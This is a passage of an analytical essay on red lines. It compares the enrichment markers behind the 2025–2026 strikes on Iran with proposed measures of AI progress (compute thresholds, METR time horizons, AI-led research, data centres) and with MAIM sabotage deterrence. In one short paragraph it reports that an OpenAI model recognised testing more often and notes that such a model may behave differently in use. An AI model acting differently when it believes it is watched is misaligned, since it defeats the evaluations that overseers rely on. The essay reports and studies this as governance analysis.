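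By then, the red line had changed. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US carrying out 'major combat operations' in Iran* (2026), the United States and Israel had repeatedly warned that they would strike again if Iran pressed ahead with its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. Iran could not have known which repairs, purchases or missile tests would count as pressing ahead.

Trump announced the war in a video on 28 February. He described the objective as "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime" and then recounted Iranian attacks on Americans since the seizure of the US embassy in 1979 (Miller Center transcript). He also said that Iran had rejected every opportunity to give up its nuclear ambitions (The New York Sun, *President Trump’s Full Statement Announcing ‘Major Combat Operations’ in Iran*). He accused Iran of planning missiles that could reach the United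 States and urged Iranians to take over their government (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2026).

Ten days into the war, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) set out the legal case. Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that Iran had massively expanded its missile production to create "a shield" behind which it could rebuild its nuclear programme. He did not mention an enrichment level, a stock of uranium or a breakout time.

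This argument put the danger several steps further away than in 2025. Iran would first have to build enough missiles to deter an attack, then restore its enrichment plants or recover its buried uranium, enrich it further, and make a weapon. Each step was plausible, and an attacker has good reason to act before a rival's defences recover. But the argument was about Iran's future ability to resist bombing, which enrichment levels don't measure. It was closer to Barak's zone of immunity than to any red line on uranium.

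Nuclear sites were also a smaller part of the target list in 2026. Brewer describes that year's strikes as aimed at toppling the government and destroying its conventional forces. The opening attacks killed Khamenei. In March, Iran's Mission to the United Nations complained of strikes on the Natanz site on the 1st and the 21st, and of one on the 17th that landed 350 metres from the Bushehr power plant. In April it added a heavy water plant and a uranium processing site, both hit on 27 March. The strikes it reported near Bushehr still carried the old danger of bombing a fuelled reactor, because the reactor there was working.

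Uranium became central to the dispute again when the two sides began to negotiate. They signed a 14-point memorandum in June, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting resumed in July. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reported that by late November talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium, while Washington sought written guarantees that Iran would eliminate it and never resume enrichment.

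Iran now treats giving up the uranium as a red line of its own. On 21 November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called giving up the stock a red line, and the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council insisted that it would not go to another country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported.

On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while its naval blockade of Iranian ports continued. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Iran's chief negotiator responded by threatening to stop other countries' oil exports from the Gulf. Qatar was still passing messages between the parties. According to Al Bayan's *ترامب: حصار إيران ناجح 100 % ولا أسعى لاتفاق* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom reported that American and Israeli officials were discussing a further attack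 on specific targets, including nuclear sites.

### Imminence

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and some other governments also accept force against an imminent attack. Just Security distinguishes this from preventive self-defence, which would let a state attack to stop a danger that has not yet taken shape. Even in 2003, Washington justified its invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had broken a ceasefire resolution, rather than by relying on that theory.

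A lawyer judging whether an attack is imminent needs to know whether the other state intends to attack, how soon it could, and whether anything short of force would stop it. Enrichment to 60 percent provides little evidence on any of these questions. It does weaken Iran's claim that its programme was purely peaceful, but evidence that a state wants the option of a bomb does not show that it is about to use one. According to UN Egypt, Iran's UN ambassador repeated the claim that the programme was peaceful in 2026, when he denied that Iran had posed an imminent threat.

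Even with a breakout time of zero, Iran would still have to build a device, fit it to a missile or find another way to deliver it, and decide to start a nuclear war with a stronger opponent. Estimates for building the device alone ran to months. A short breakout time was therefore a weak legal justification for air strikes, although it was politically effective because it is a measure of time.

Supporters of the strikes can reasonably reply that a government that waits until a nuclear attack is imminent in the ordinary sense may be unable to stop it, because the last steps are quick and easy to hide. Danon and Sa'ar's "last window of opportunity" argument shifts the question from when Iran would attack to when Israel would lose its chance to prevent the attack. If the law is to allow that, however, someone has to specify how long before an attack that chance can be lost. Netanyahu's estimate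 that a finished weapon could take up to a year does not show that the last chance came in mid-June, two days before a round of talks. The argument would also apply to other countries that could build a bomb within months, such as Japan, unless evidence about their intentions sets them apart.

In 2026 Waltz tried to supply that evidence from history, writing that any analysis of imminence had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". That record is relevant to what Iran might do with a bomb, but conduct going back to 1979 cannot explain why the threat became imminent in February 2026. Just Security adds that any right of self-defence arising from the embassy hostage-taking expired long ago, and that Washington did not cite the hostages even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. A week after Waltz's letter, the director of the US National Counterterrorism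 Center resigned, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

Both governments also claimed that they were already in an armed conflict with Iran, which would mean they did not need to show that an attack was imminent. Israel's claim has some merit, since Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024. However, a ceasefire had ended the fighting of June 2025, which weakens the claim. Just Security argues that the claim confuses the rules for conducting a war with the rules for starting one. Its earlier article, *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, objected that the June 2025 letter never identified which Iranian attack on Israel justified American force.

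Self-defence must also be necessary, so the United States declared in both letters that peaceful means were exhausted. But in June 2025 a meeting was already scheduled, and in February 2026 Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week.

### Did the markers cause the strikes?

One explanation is that leaders acted because they would no longer tolerate the levels the markers had reached. By the spring of 2025 Iran was adding about a bomb's worth of 60 percent enriched uranium each month. Its breakout time left almost no time to respond, and there were signs that it was shortening the steps from material to weapon. Brewer calls the weapons work a key factor in Israel's decision. Israel's choice of targets also fits this explanation. In October 2024 it avoided the enrichment plants but hit a building that Iran had used for high-explosives tests in its old weapons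 programme.

Neither the enrichment level nor breakout time changed much between 2022 and 2025, so neither easily explains why Israel attacked in 2025 rather than earlier. The stock of highly enriched uranium did grow, but Netanyahu said he gave the order in November 2024, when the latest reading was 182 kg, enough for about four bombs. He was therefore preparing to attack before Iran began the steep increase that brought the stock to enough for nine.

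A short breakout time can also be a reason not to attack, since a government that truly believed Iran was days from having a bomb should have been very wary of provoking it. Brewer suggests that Israel was undeterred because it doubted Iran's threats to build a weapon and trusted its intelligence to reveal any attempt in time. If so, Israeli planners did not treat the shortest breakout estimate as the time they had to respond.

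The other explanation is opportunity. In late 2024 Iran lost Hezbollah's protection, its best air defences and, when the Assad government in Syria fell, its only allied state. Brewer also thinks Trump's willingness to approve an attack was probably crucial. The United States joined only after nine days of Israeli bombing had left Iran's airspace largely open. It then used its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, the site whose depth had worried Barak in 2012.

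The 2026 war supports this explanation more strongly. Iran was not enriching, and nobody outside Iran could produce a new figure, but the attack was far larger. Brewer links it to Iran's weakness, the mass protests at the start of the year and fears that Iran was rebuilding its forces. Just Security reports that Trump nearly attacked in January, after threatening to intervene if the government cracked down on protesters. He held off because Israel and American commanders wanted better defences against retaliation. The date of the attack reportedly depended on a chance to kill Khamenei.

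But opportunity does not fully explain the strikes. Iran's weakness made an attack easier, but Israel and the United States do not bomb every weak opponent. They had spent two decades treating Iran's enrichment as a danger that might require force, and without that history an approaching deadline or a gap in the air defences would have given them little reason to attack. Opportunity also does not explain why American forces struck only Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

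The two explanations also overlap. Netanyahu said he expected Iran to rush for a bomb once it had lost Hezbollah, so the loss that made an attack easier also made it seem more urgent to him. Public evidence is not enough to separate these effects with confidence, particularly because much of it comes from leaders defending decisions they had already made. Most likely, the markers made Iran a target and the changes of late 2024 determined the timing of the 2025 strikes. The markers mattered less in 2026, since even the public case for attacking rested mostly on missiles and Iran's record.

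### What an attacker gained from the markers

Whatever their part in the decision, the markers gave an attacker a reason that other governments recognised, a deadline, and a list of buildings.

The shared markers helped Israel win support in June 2025. The IAEA had reported a growing stock of enriched uranium for years, and its board had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Three days after Israel attacked, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and repeated that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. In 2026, without new figures, the United States found less support for its war. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation because they considered the war illegal. The 2026 war was also larger than the 2025 one and killed Iran's leader, so the missing figures may have mattered less than its scale. The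 Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2 December 2026) still gave the stock of about 440 kg, an old figure, and Iran's refusal to account for it as the reason for the air strikes.

The deadlines were less firm than they sounded. Enrichment has no dated event like the start-up of a reactor, so leaders set their own deadlines, such as Trump's sixty days or Israel's last window. Netanyahu had expected Iran to reach his 2012 line by the following summer, and the attack he planned for April 2025 slipped to June without any report that Iran had passed a point of no return. A rising estimate of how many bombs Iran could make helps those arguing for an attack, because it makes delay look dangerous every month, but it doesn't show when waiting becomes worse than attacking.

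Enrichment needs large plants, and Iran had declared its main ones to the IAEA, which identified them in its reports. A government that had persuaded others that enrichment was the danger could then point to the places where it happened. The uranium itself was a harder target. Brewer notes that the strikes of June 2025 left Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

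Iran's nuclear chief, Eslami, said in November 2026 that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel. Iranian officials have also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about their facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

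## Whether AI progress has a comparable scale

Enrichment worked as a shared marker because it has a single scale, 60 percent means the same thing every year, and for a long time outside inspectors took the readings and gave them to rival governments at the same time. Analysts could use the readings to estimate how much time was left before a country could have enough material for a bomb. No measure of AI progress does all of this. The four that come closest, in different ways, are the computation used to train a model, the length of the tasks it can complete, the share of AI research done by AI, and the size of the data centres used for AI.

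Any of them would have to stand in for a danger much less definite than a bomb. Much of the worry is about *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, since what matters is how far one country is ahead of another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that people can specify how a system might fail in nuclear power and aerospace, but cannot yet do this for general-purpose AI that works on open-ended tasks.

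AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. When the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft caught radioactive samples on paper filters, though some senior Americans refused to believe the evidence until they saw more. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, expects no similar way to detect the first deployment of a superintelligence, and thinks people may take time to agree that it has arrived.

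### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It resembles separative work because it measures physical effort and a developer can calculate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

Lawmakers have drawn lines on this scale. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. All three thresholds are powers of ten, like the sums of money that nearly all of Schelling's players wrote down, but Europe and the American states chose different powers. Developers whose models cross a threshold mainly have to assess and report risks. Jackson and colleagues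 point out that lawmakers have largely left open how developers should assess them.

Uranium enrichment cannot exceed 100 percent U-235, but training compute has no maximum, since a developer with enough chips can always train a larger model. Nobody has identified an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Delaney notes that a country could also increase the size of its training runs in small steps, so that its rivals never see a clear jump.

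The bigger problem is that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Published estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to about sixtyfold, probably in part because they count different kinds of improvement. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer could match it with 10²⁵ operations in about two years. At a sixtyfold gain, this would take less than seven months. A legal threshold set between those two amounts would cover the first model but miss the equally capable later one.

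By contrast, making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium with the same tails will take as much separative work fifty years from now as it does today. Better centrifuges let a plant do that work faster, but they don't reduce it.

A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. A kilogram of 60 percent uranium, by contrast, always takes more separative work to produce than a kilogram of 20 percent uranium made with the same tails. Epoch AI also had to estimate the compute because OpenAI had not published the figure.

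In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies were using. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It argues that anyone tracking a rival should watch algorithms, model architectures and efficient use of data as closely as chips and data centres. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow because satellites cannot photograph algorithms.

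### The length of tasks

Testing what a model can do avoids the problem of efficiency, because an equally capable model gets the same result however little compute its developer used. The best-known test comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It gives people and AI models many of the same tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. METR also publishes a stricter version that uses 80 percent.

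Like breakout time, the time horizon reduces a technical subject to hours and months. It has also grown steadily. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's newest update, published on 20 November, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

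A red line needs a level, though, and the levels move a great deal when METR changes how it measures them.

| Model | Time horizon | What differs between the readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 or 3.6 minutes | Old or new set of tasks |
| GPT-5 | 138 or 214 minutes | Old or new set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours or 70 minutes | Success half the time, or 80 percent of the time |
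| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | How METR scored cheating by the model |

The first two models got different results in January because METR had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs the tests, though METR attributes little of the difference to the software. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 12-hour reading. METR published the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals more than sixteen months of progress.

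The human times are uncertain too. METR's January suite included 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time as well.

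The trend is fairly reliable but individual measurements are not, which makes it hard to set a limit. Suppose two governments agreed on a limit of a 100-hour time horizon. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would correspond to more than four months of progress, so one government could believe in good faith that the limit was four months away while the other believed that a model had passed it four months ago.

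Equal steps along the scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More broadly, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, wants a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

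Equal increases in enrichment percentage don't take equal work either, since the first few points take most of it. But engineers have an exact formula for converting percentages into work, so the uneven scale never confused specialists. Fithian's curve is a first step toward a similar conversion for AI, though it is based on tests on a particular set of tasks.

### What the tests leave out

METR mostly uses tasks that a computer or a person can mark as right or wrong. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests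 of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI does worse inside companies than METR's chart suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the chart with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Their 50 percent horizon on this work was therefore probably under four hours, while METR that same autumn estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a working week.

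This doesn't show that METR is wrong, since the two kinds of work differ and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this choice may have changed as its models improved. Even if both readings are sound, the disagreement is damaging for a shared marker, because a government that feared a rival would cite the reading of a week, while the rival would cite the reading of a few hours.

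Testing can also change the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the safety documentation for OpenAI's latest models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use, whereas inspecting uranium does not change its enrichment.

Unlike an inspectorate, METR may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it entirely because its capacity is limited, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks the results. When Metavert consulted the page's data on 6 October 2026, METR had last logged an update on 8 May. The IAEA would have issued at least one report on Iran in those five months, and its inspectors could not skip a plant for lack of capacity.

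### AI's share of AI research

Many forecasters worry most about the point at which AI speeds up its own development, often called *recursive self-improvement*. The share of AI research that AI already does would be a more direct measure of that danger than compute or task length. It could also be expressed as a percentage from 0 to 100.

In September 2026 Anthropic published such a percentage, saying that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Those dates deserve little confidence because the extrapolation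 rests on six months of a company's ratings of itself.

The percentage also depends on what counts as leading. OpenAI reports a different quantity, the share of tasks of a given length that its agents finish by themselves. Between March and October, this rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for longer ones. It also varies widely by type of work, with OpenAI giving 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent cannot be compared directly, whereas the 60 percent enrichment that Iran announced had a shared definition.

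The most thorough outside measurement so far appeared on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company, look at internal data, and interview about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

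They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that reasonable changes to the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than other companies do.

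METR stated other weaknesses as well, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. However, the estimate could be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but was very unsure of that.

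Staff gave a far higher number in informal polls on the company's Slack, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the company by the same amount. So in one month at one company, total progress was about twice as fast by one measure, and AI made staff about 12 times as productive by another.

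METR was also confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training compute more quickly, so a rival who watched only compute would have missed it.

### Readings that a company can black out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

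Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

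The second reason points to a difference from uranium. An inspector can report that Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent without teaching anyone how to enrich it, but someone who explains convincingly why a company's AI research has sped up may teach its competitors to do the same. The IAEA's reports also had a drawback, since Iran feared that they would help an attacker choose targets. But the agency could publish the evidence for its main number, while METR could publish only part of its evidence.

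METR's reviewers also compared what Anthropic knew privately with what it had told the public. In August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Public figures of this kind are hard to rely on because they can understate the speed-up without being false.

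Anthropic has declared an early-warning level for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning level. The public learned this 113 days later. That is about three times as long as the IAEA took to confirm the Fordow particles to its member states.

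OpenAI has been more open about its own threshold, announcing that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its "High" level for AI self-improvement. It has also called for a legal requirement that developers track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Such a requirement could produce regular readings, but without a common definition and outside checks, they would resemble Iran's declarations without inspectors to verify them.

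For now, AI companies decide which outside evaluators get access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, but that they would still be far less independent than bank examiners. Critics doubt that METR can be a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. Iran also expelled inspectors, but it had to break a treaty obligation to do so.

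### Data centres

Data centres are the nearest thing AI has to Natanz. They are large and need a lot of electricity and cooling, and analysts can estimate their power from satellite images and building permits without anyone's consent. Power is a physical quantity with a fixed meaning, and rivals can estimate it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that countries can probably see a lot of each other's AI projects at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

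From a data centre's power, it is possible to do something like a breakout calculation. Take a site that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and needs 1.4 kW including cooling and other equipment. Suppose also that training uses a third of the peak speed. Then

1 GW / 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000 chips

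700,000 × 10¹⁵ / 3 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second

10²⁶ / (2.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 430,000 seconds, or about 5 days.

The site could pass the Californian threshold in five days, or less with newer chips. The calculation has the same form as dividing SWU by a plant's annual capacity, but it gives only the time needed to reach a number set in a statute. With uranium, analysts knew how much work it took to produce enough material for a bomb and what that material could be used for. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing that number.

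Outsiders also can't see what the chips are doing. A company may use the same building to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. At an enrichment plant, inspectors could answer the equivalent question by taking a swab. AI Frontiers also doubts that intelligence agencies could track a dozen or more laboratories, many spread over several sites.

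The speed-up at Anthropic would have been especially hard to see from the air. The company built the new models over about six months and kept them for internal use. It finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Satellite images might have shown a busy building throughout, but they would have looked the same if the company had been doing ordinary customer work.

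### Three months between reports

Quarterly reports were frequent enough to track Iran's enriched uranium because the stock grew slowly for most of the period. Even at its fastest, in spring 2025, the stock of 60 percent uranium grew by only about half between two reports. An AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by nearly 80 percent in a quarter, and at METR's January estimate of an 89-day doubling time, it doubles. AI time horizons have been growing at about that speed for more than two years.

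METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If its main estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in twenty-two weeks. Anthropic also finished training at least one new model during the visit. METR published its findings a week after the visit ended, which is fast for an organisation of its size, but they were already partly out of date.

It is harder to say how much warning these markers give, because AI progress has no agreed end point to count down to. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. Most people in the same community think such risks are more likely a few years away. Naam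 thinks that real-world data undercuts the fast forecasts and that the gap is widening. Estimates of Iran's breakout time also varied, from zero to several weeks in 2022, but everyone was estimating the time needed to produce roughly the same quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

### The features side by side

| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Training compute | Task length | AI's share of AI research | Data centres |
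|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordered scale | Yes | Yes, but it can misrank models | Roughly | Within one company | Yes, for power |
| Known end | 100 percent | None | None | 100 percent, of a share each company defines | None |
| Same meaning next year | Yes | No, since training gets more efficient | Shifts with tasks and scoring | Unproven | Yes for power, no for what it can produce |
| Link to a known danger | Tested weapons | None established | None established | Closest, but untested | None established |
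| Who takes the reading | IAEA inspectors, until June 2025 | Developers; outsiders estimate | METR and others | Companies; METR once at Anthropic | Anyone with satellite images |
| Can a rival read it? | Yes | Only as an estimate | Yes, from published tests of released models | Only what companies publish | Size yes, use no |
| Number in law | 20 percent | 10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in California and New York | None | None | None |
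| Unit the public understands | Percent | No | Hours | Percent | Partly |
| Time it leaves | A year in 2016, days in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

AI progress has some comparable features, including numbers in law, a trend in task length that has survived several reanalyses, and physical sites that outsiders can count. Outsiders with access to a released model can also test it without visiting the company, as METR does for its chart, whereas an Israeli laboratory could not order a uranium sample from Natanz. Rivals may not get that access directly, since OpenAI does not offer its models in China and Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies, but they can read the results that others publish.

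Outsiders have much less access to companies' internal models, which were decisive in METR's assessment. With only the released models, thezvi thinks, someone could have argued that Anthropic's pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

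## The dispute over red lines for AI

Some strategists want governments to threaten a rival's AI projects much as Israel and the United States threatened Iran's enrichment plants. The best-known version of this proposal appears in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time.

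*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper predicts that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because a rival that controlled such a system might dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone, itself included. States would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for sole dominance, and the fear of sabotage would discourage such bids.

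The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear attack. Unlike retaliation under MAD, sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival has done any harm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work. The comparison fits, but Iran's opponents disagreed for years about which Iranian act should trigger bombing.

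### What would bring sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that *Superintelligence Strategy* is directed against "destabilizing AI projects" without defining them precisely. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists some critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research that needs no people. Hendrycks later gave an example on the social network X of thousands of AIs doing AI research entirely by themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an *intelligence recursion*, as distinct from present research, in which AI assists people.

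MIRI describes a response that would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks, and finally to hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A rival could back down at each stage. According to AI Frontiers, the plan also includes building data centres in remote areas, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians.

Full automation has some merit as a marker because, like Schelling's "no gas", it lies at the end of a scale. But a company that kept a few people on hand to approve experiments could say its research was not fully autonomous, much as Israel's ambassador argued that an untested bomb had not been introduced. Claude's share of Anthropic's research is 26 percent by the company's count, and nobody has said how much higher it would have to be to count as a recursion.

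Hendrycks and Khoja reject artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar candidate for a red line, as too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations. AGI roughly means AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that a few writers say AGI already exists. A government that threatened war over AGI might find that its rival had already crossed the line by some definitions.

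A company may also have its own reasons for saying that it has reached AGI, such as wanting government support. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise that the think tank ran six times. The players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Then a leading American company asked them for government support, having passed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

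### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI drew on the literature about deterrence to list what a threat of this kind needs:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
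7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks MAIM's main problem lies in the conditions the red line itself must meet. A red line at fully automated AI research would block the route that matters if recursive self-improvement is the only quick way to superintelligence, but it would be incomplete if a country could gain a commanding lead while people still directed the research.

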